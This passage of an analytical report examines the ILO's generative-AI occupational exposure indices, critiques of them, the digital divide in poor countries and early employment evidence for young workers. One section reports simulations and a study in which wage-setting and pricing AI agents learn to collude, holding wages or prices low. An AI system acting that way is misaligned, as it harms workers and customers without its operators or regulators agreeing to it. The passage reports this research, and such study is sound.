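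Under these rules, an occupation can count as exposed while another with a higher average score does not. Car, taxi and van drivers average only 0.28 but count as exposed because their task scores vary widely (0.28 + 0.23 = 0.51). Telecommunications engineering technicians average 0.45 but do not count as exposed because their scores hardly vary (0.45 + 0.04 = 0.49). The "one in four" headline figure therefore includes taxi drivers, shop assistants and market stallholders, even though only some of their tasks have much to do with generative AI.

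Some occupations are also right at the boundary between two gradients. General office clerks have an average of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10, so they only just meet both conditions for gradient 4. A slightly lower average would move the occupation to gradient 3. Gmyrek's public chart includes the task scores, so other researchers can test different cut-offs.

### The 2025 results

Gradient 4 contains 13 occupations. Most are clerical, such as payroll clerks and typists, but the group now includes financial analysts and web developers. Clerical scores fell on average after 2023. GPT-4 had scored some tasks, such as taking meeting notes and scheduling appointments, as high as 0.9, but two years of use showed that they still needed considerable human effort. Scores for software, data and finance jobs rose because the models could by then handle images and sound and carry out some multi-step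 tasks on their own.

Worldwide, 24 per cent of workers are in one of the four gradients. The share is 34 per cent in high-income countries and 11 per cent in low-income ones. Gradient 4 accounts for 4.7 per cent of women's employment and 2.4 per cent of men's. The gap is wider in high-income countries, at 9.6 and 3.5 per cent, because clerical jobs are more common there and women hold a large share of them.

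Like the 2023 figures, these assume that poor countries could use the technology as easily as rich ones. Gmyrek's 2026 paper with World Bank economists corrects for internet access and for differences in what workers actually do.

### Why the two indices cannot be compared directly

The difference between the 2023 and 2025 indices should not be read as a trend, because their scores come from different procedures. The automation group had 2.3 per cent of world employment in 2023, and gradient 4 has 3.3 per cent in the 2025 index. The rules for the two categories are almost identical, but the 2025 scores vary much less within each occupation, which is enough by itself to move occupations between categories.

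Suppose an occupation averages 0.62 in both years. With a standard deviation of 0.15, it fails the test for the top group, because 0.62 − 0.15 = 0.47. With a standard deviation of 0.08, it passes, at 0.54. The effect is reversed at the lower end, where an occupation that averages 0.36 counts as exposed with a standard deviation of 0.16 but not with one of 0.10. A narrower spread of scores therefore tends to enlarge the top group and shrink the bottom one, even if the technology has not changed.

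The 2023 figure for the "big unknown", 16.2 per cent of world employment, is probably too high. It also appears in the text of the journal version, but a chart in the same article gives 9.1 per cent. None of the chart's four country income groups exceeds 11.6 per cent, and a world average can't be higher than all of its parts. The 2025 paper includes the 16.2 per cent when it reports that the groups below the top one fell from 29.2 to 20.5 per cent of world employment. With 9.1 per cent, the fall would be only from about 22 to 20.5 per cent.

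### How good are the scores?

Most of the Polish respondents knew little about generative AI. Half had never used it, and another 26 per cent used it only a few times a year. Many did not know the tasks either, and for 91.5 per cent of the tasks, respondents did not report doing anything similar in their own work. The broad group of professionals, for example, includes both nurses and programmers, and a nurse has no special insight into database design. This unfamiliarity with the tasks weakens the case for asking workers, which was that they know the job.

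Gmyrek and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They considered giving more weight to people who used AI often or did similar work, but there were too few of them. They also saw no good way to decide whose opinion was credible, since someone who expects AI to transform their job may be well informed or just anxious. They reply that the survey was only a starting point, which the experts then corrected. This is a fair defence for welding, where the correction was large and clearly right. It is less convincing for specialised office work, because the experts had to be familiar with generative AI but did not need expertise in designing or developing it.

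The team deliberately chose people who understood labour markets, because it believed technology specialists tend to overstate what machines can do at work. It cites a forecasting tournament that Karger and colleagues reported on in 2023, but the tournament was about existential risk, which has little to do with office tasks. A better example is garment sewing, which earlier studies expected machines to take over, but handling soft fabric turned out to be too difficult. Still, that failure involved machines that handle physical objects, so it is weak evidence about whether software can prepare a set of accounts. A panel with both kinds of expert would have been safer.

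The age of the models is now a bigger problem. GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 date from 2024, and newer models have far surpassed them. The survey's introduction described generative AI as a tool for writing, translating, reading text aloud, programming and working with images, but did not mention agents, which can operate other software and complete long tasks on their own. The team tried OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, as an arbiter and got very similar results, but that check is also out of date.

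Gmyrek and colleagues call their estimates a snapshot of early 2025 and an upper limit on the jobs that generative AI could affect if employers adopted it fully. That limit applies only to the technology of the time. By late 2026 the scores for office and software work are probably too low. Those for welding or hairdressing remain more accurate, because the obstacle to using AI in those jobs is physical.

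### Criticism from inside the ILO, and other measures

Ernst and four co-authors directly criticise the 2025 index in an ILO research brief, *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026). They cite the index as an example of asking ordinary workers what AI can do, and object that workers often misjudge technology out of fear or unfamiliarity, so such surveys partly measure how threatened people feel. They see the opposite weakness in AI models that score tasks, which may overrate their own abilities. They acknowledge that the 2025 index combines several kinds of evidence and is a rare exception in a field that relies mostly on American data.

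Ernst and colleagues also object that all such indices score the tasks of today's jobs. Their example is the typewriter mechanic. A task-based index would have given the mechanic a low score because no machine could adjust a typewriter's springs and levers, but the job disappeared when offices switched to computers.

Some other methods start from the abilities a job requires instead of opinions about its tasks. The EU's European Training Foundation (ETF, 2025) compares this approach with the ILO's for primary school teachers. The ability-based approach considers oral comprehension and written expression, while the ILO's considers tasks such as keeping discipline and planning excursions. According to the ILO brief, a leading ability-based measure places education among the more exposed fields, whereas the ILO's 2025 index classes primary school teachers as not exposed. The ILO's result seems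 more plausible, because understanding speech is only a small part of managing a room full of children.

*Revisiting the occupational impact of AI in the generative AI era* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, links 352 AI benchmarks to abilities, tasks and occupations. Its method can track exposure from 2008 to 2024, which the ILO's two indices cannot. But it weights the benchmarks by how much research they attract, so its results may partly reflect what interests researchers. *The OECD AI exposure measure* also covers robotics and machine vision, which the ILO team left out to isolate generative AI.

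The choice of measure affects whether AI appears to threaten low-paid or high-paid workers. The ILO brief compares several measures with wages. Frey and Osborne's older automation scores have a correlation of −0.56 with wages, so the jobs rated most at risk tend to be badly paid. On the newer measures, better-paid jobs tend to be more exposed, with a correlation of 0.28 for the ILO's 2023 index and 0.54 for an ability-based measure by Felten and colleagues.

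## What do they expect AI to do to employment, and does the evidence agree?

Gmyrek, Berg and Ernst expect generative AI to change many more jobs than it eliminates. US payroll data up to June 2026 support this for employment as a whole, but young workers in exposed occupations have fallen well behind their peers. The evidence is thinner for Gmyrek's expectation that poor countries will feel the job losses before the productivity gains, and for Ernst's view that software that holds down wages is a bigger threat than job loss.

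### Why poor countries may lose first

The 2025 index is calculated as if a worker in Mali could use a chatbot as easily as one in Switzerland. Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta had already questioned this kind of assumption in a 2024 World Bank study of Latin America and the Caribbean. They found that nearly half the jobs that could benefit from augmentation were unable to, because the workers lacked basic digital technology at work.

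In their March 2026 paper, Gmyrek and colleagues extend the analysis to 135 countries with 67 per cent of world employment. They treat gradients 1 and 2 of the index, about 17 per cent of employment, as jobs that AI would mainly augment, and gradients 3 and 4, about 8 per cent, as jobs at higher risk of automation. Rich countries have far more of the jobs at risk, while the jobs open to augmentation are spread more evenly. Poor countries therefore seem at first to get a fair share of the gains and few of the losses.

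The gap between countries widens once internet access is taken into account. In Mali, 12 per cent of jobs are exposed, but only 10 per cent of the workers in them have internet access, so just 1.2 per cent of all workers hold an exposed job and could actually use the technology. In Switzerland, about a third of jobs are exposed and all of those workers are online, so the share stays the same. The Swiss share is nearly three times Mali's before the adjustment and more than 25 times afterwards.

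The same gap exists within a single occupation. Shop assistants make up 6.7 per cent of employment in Poland and 5.1 per cent in Guinea-Bissau. Nearly all shop assistants in Poland have internet access, compared with 4.3 per cent in Guinea-Bissau. Across the 49 countries for which the researchers could estimate access, 66.9 million jobs lack it, or 15.1 per cent of the 441.8 million open to augmentation.

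Poor internet connections delay the benefits of AI but do little to protect workers whose jobs are at risk of automation, because most of those jobs are office jobs. A data entry clerk works at a computer in any country, whereas a market trader or a driver may not use one at all. Among university graduates in low-income countries, 13.2 per cent hold jobs at risk, and 72 per cent of those workers are already online.

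Jobs at risk make up less than 3 per cent of employment in low-income countries, but they are often among the better jobs there. Gmyrek and colleagues also fear a "white-collar bypass", in which AI takes over office work before poor countries have developed the clerical jobs that helped women in rich countries enter the workforce.

Even where an internet connection makes it possible to replace a clerk with AI, it may not be worthwhile. Clerks in Mali earn much less than clerks in Switzerland, so an employer saves less by replacing them. The paper does not model how employers make that choice. Its most direct evidence of losses in developing countries comes from a 2025 study by Betai and Chen of a large online labour marketplace. After ChatGPT's launch, the number of service jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by an average of 39 per cent, and the total value of the contracts by 48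 per cent. Most of the clients were in high-income countries, so the study is weak evidence of what local employers in poor countries will do.

### The same occupation involves different work

The index also gives an accountant in Ghana the same score as one in Japan. To see whether their work is the same, Gmyrek and colleagues used two surveys of what people do at work, the OECD's PIAAC and the World Bank's STEP, which together cover 46 countries. The questions include how often workers read manuals and how often they need at least 30 minutes to find a good solution to a problem.

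Workers in exposed occupations did less analytical work and more manual work in poorer countries. When the researchers adjusted the exposure scores for these differences, Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka dropped in the ranking, while Japan and Singapore rose. They conclude that standard indices, including their own, probably overstate exposure in poor countries.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. In the 15 STEP countries, an average of 38 per cent of the answers to the reading questions were missing. The researchers therefore used the PIAAC data to estimate how each type of task relates to computer use, then predicted STEP workers' tasks from their computer use alone. A finding that workers in those countries do fewer analytical tasks largely means that they use computers less. An earlier study by Caunedo and colleagues did find that such predictions correlate strongly with the raw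 answers, which gives the method some support. The STEP surveys also cover only urban workers and date from 2012 to 2016.

The paper's two main findings are in tension. If clerks in poor countries use computers less and handle more paper, AI can take over less of their work, and job losses should come more slowly than the internet figures suggest.

The internet figures measure access at home or for private use, and someone with a connection at home may have no computer at work, so the 66.9 million is probably too low. The 2024 study looked at technology at work and found a much larger gap, though only for one region. For 18 countries, including India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, the surveys had no data on internet access, so a statistical model predicted it from each worker's education, occupation and other characteristics. The model was right for 83 per cent of the people whose access was known.

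China is missing because the researchers had no microdata (records of individual workers) for it. This is the main reason the 135 countries cover only 31 per cent of employment in upper-middle-income countries. Many of the other countries lack detailed data on occupations, so the researchers filled the gaps with exposure figures from similar countries.

### Why Ernst thinks the threat to jobs is overestimated

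Ernst was cautiously optimistic about AI before generative AI existed in its present form. In the 2019 article *Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Ernst, Merola and Samaan argued that AI could raise productivity, especially among low-skilled workers, and that developing countries could benefit because some applications need much less capital than older technologies. They worried most about inequality. They thought training would not be enough to spread the gains, so they also proposed profit sharing, taxes on digital capital and shorter working hours.

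By December 2025 Ernst was telling Chen that people tend to overestimate AI's effect on jobs. Forecasters had predicted 10 to 15 years earlier that AI would affect 40 to 50 per cent of jobs, and he saw no sign of anything so drastic. His observation is a weak test of those forecasts, because AI can affect a job without eliminating it.

His other, better argument is that new technologies usually take a long time to spread through companies, so neither employment nor productivity statistics show much yet. Slow adoption can explain why large losses have not happened so far, but it gives no reason to think they won't happen once companies have adapted.

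Ernst went further in Beijing, probably in March 2026, since he cited a study that the AI company Anthropic had released that month. Yang reports in *AI 'collusion' forcing down wages a bigger threat than job-stealing robots* that Ernst said labour markets were not "anywhere close to major disruption". The study found that companies use AI for far fewer tasks than it could theoretically do, a gap Ernst attributed to regulation, the difficulty of connecting AI to existing systems, and the need for human oversight. He saw a greater danger in "algorithmic collusion", which could quietly lower wages and make workplaces less safe.

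### Could algorithms collude to lower wages?

In ordinary wage collusion, employers agree not to outbid one another for workers. In algorithmic collusion, the programs that set wages can keep them low without any such agreement. Suppose two companies hire from the same pool of workers, and each uses a program that sets its wage offers and learns from the resulting profits. If one program raises its offer, it attracts more workers until the other program raises its offer too, and then both companies pay more. After many rounds, the programs may learn to keep their offers low.

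Dawid, Harting and Neugart (2023), in *Implications of algorithmic wage setting on online labor platforms*, simulated two companies that use learning programs to set wages, partly to explain the low pay that Berg, Rani and their co-authors had found in 2018. In the model, competition leads to a wage of 19.6 and full collusion to 5.2. A common type of learning program usually ended close to the competitive wage. But when the researchers switched off a feature called experience replay, so that the program learned only from the latest round, wages ended close to 5.2 in most runs. This happened even when neither company could see the other's offers, so the threat of retaliation cannot be the whole explanation.

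Collusion also broke down as the number of companies grew, and with four or five, wages returned to near the competitive level. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a study of AI agents that set prices, found a similar pattern. Three agents kept prices 36 per cent above the competitive benchmark, but with five the gap was 3 per cent, and mixing different types of algorithm prevented collusion entirely. If wages work the same way, the danger is greatest where a few employers dominate and use similar software.

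Evidence from real employers is less worrying. Cullen, Li and Perez-Truglia (2022), in *What's My Employee Worth?*, studied a US payroll company's tool that shows employers the typical market salary for each job. Employers could use this shared information to hold pay down together. The study compared 586 firms that gained access to the tool with 1,419 similar firms that did not. Firms that had paid new hires more than the market median reduced their offers, and those that had paid less raised them. Average pay barely changed, and pay in low-skilled jobs rose by 5.0 to 6.7 per cent, depending on the comparison group. Because managers still made the decisions, the study does not rule out collusion between programs that set wages themselves.

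Such programs seem to be spreading. Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages* reviewed 500 AI vendors and judged 20 highly likely to sell systems that use machine learning to set individual workers' pay. An employer can use such a system to underpay people without colluding with anyone. Bloomberg Law's *Algorithmic Price-Setting Gets Antitrust Scrutiny Across Sectors* (2025) reports that private plaintiffs in the United States filed dozens of lawsuits over algorithmic price-fixing in 2025, but its examples concern what customers pay, in industries such as housing and hotels.

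The evidence for wage collusion therefore comes mainly from simulations. Ernst may be right that it deserves more attention, but there is little evidence that it is a bigger concern than job loss.

### What has happened to employment so far

The most detailed evidence comes from the United States. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed the payroll records of millions of workers up to June 2026. They found no evidence of widespread job displacement, which supports Ernst. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

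The 19 per cent is a relative gap, so employment in the exposed group did not necessarily fall by that much. For instance, if employment in both groups had started at 100 and the less exposed group had grown to 110, the exposed group would be at about 89, a fall of 11 per cent.

The gap was about 13 per cent in the first version of the study, in August 2025, and has widened steadily since. As Gmyrek and colleagues point out, that version controlled for conditions at each firm, so the gap does not simply reflect young people working for struggling companies. The losses were concentrated in occupations that AI is more likely to automate than augment, which supports the distinction the ILO team has drawn since 2023. The adjustment came mainly through fewer jobs rather than lower pay, which does not fit well with Ernst's view that wages are the greater concern.

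The ILO index could not have predicted the age gap, because it gives each occupation a single score. A 23-year-old programmer gets the same score as a 50-year-old one. One possible explanation for the gap is that AI is better at the simple tasks employers give to beginners than at work that depends on experience.

SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. The timing is a little suspicious because ChatGPT only appeared at the end of November that year, so a decline that began earlier must have had another cause, at least at first.

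The OECD (2026) is more sceptical. It concluded in August that outcomes for young people began to worsen before large language models appeared, and that the available evidence does not show that AI is causing the trend. Young workers usually suffer first in a slowdown, because they have less experience and are often on fixed-term contracts.

These findings can be reconciled because the OECD looked at young people in general, while the Stanford team compared occupations. The ILO estimates that the most exposed occupations account for 6.1 per cent of the jobs of 15- to 29-year-olds. A 19 per cent gap across all of those jobs would amount to about 1.2 per cent of youth employment (0.061 × 0.19). That would be serious for someone who had just trained as a programmer, but hard to detect in national youth unemployment figures.

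### Ernst and the ILO on young workers

The 6.1 per cent comes from the ILO's August 2026 report on youth employment. According to Swissinfo's summary of the report, *AI inhibits job prospects of young people, says Geneva-based ILO* (2026), AI makes it harder for young people to land a first job. This seems to contradict Ernst, who said in Beijing that young people's difficulties were mostly due to the economic slowdown.

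The report itself is more cautious, listing AI's effect on entry-level jobs as one of several causes, alongside slower growth, geopolitical tensions, too few new highly skilled jobs and employers who demand experience even from beginners, according to Global Issues' *After post-pandemic improvement, youth unemployment is rising again* (2026). Sukti Dasgupta, who directs the ILO department responsible for employment and skills, said AI's direct impact on jobs was "still unclear" but that people should not underestimate the risks, according to Tilo's *Global youth unemployment rises amid AI disruption* (2026).

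The ILO's figure of 5.6 million young workers who could be affected is also a hypothetical rather than a forecast, and assumes that 10 per cent of the most exposed jobs held by young people disappear.

Global youth unemployment rose only from 12.3 per cent in 2023 to 12.4 per cent in 2025, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Global youth unemployment rises amid sluggish job creation and looming AI risk* (2026). It also rose in low-income countries, but AI is unlikely to be the main cause there because few jobs are exposed to it and few workers could use it. In North America, where exposure is much higher, the rate rose from 8.3 to 9.8 per cent, and AI could plausibly have contributed.

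Ernst and the ILO mostly agree on the main causes. Ernst also accepts that AI has made it harder for young software engineers to find work, though he told Chen that such cases were relatively minor. In Beijing, he noted that China's unemployment rate for 16- to 24-year-olds, at 16.1 per cent, was lower than in some European countries, but this argument is weak because the comparison doesn't show whether AI contributed to China's rate.

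### Where the researchers disagree

Berg and Gmyrek have often warned publicly against treating exposure as a forecast. Berg called a 2024 talk at the International Monetary Fund "Exposure ≠ Impact", and Gmyrek made much the same point in his interview with the ILO. Ernst would probably agree, since his argument relies on the gap between what AI can do and what companies use it for.

They differ more on how fast AI is affecting employment. In the same month as Ernst's probable visit to Beijing, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler wrote that early market signals suggested AI's effects were "unfolding rapidly". This is partly because the three draw largely on evidence about online freelancers and young Americans in exposed jobs, while Ernst, a macroeconomist, looks mainly at whole labour markets. The payroll data to June 2026 fit both descriptions, but the widening gap for young workers makes it harder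 to call their problems minor.

Ernst's and Gmyrek's papers differ more clearly on developing countries. In 2019 Ernst and his co-authors emphasised that cheap AI tools could help poorer countries and low-skilled workers. Gmyrek and his co-authors now expect AI to help higher-income workers most at first, and to disrupt jobs in poor countries before it makes many people there more productive. Their paper came seven years later, after a new generation of technology, so Ernst may have changed his mind. The proposed remedies are still compatible. Gmyrek and his co-authors call for better digital infrastructure and labour-market policies, and Ernst wants stronger social protection for people who have to change jobs.
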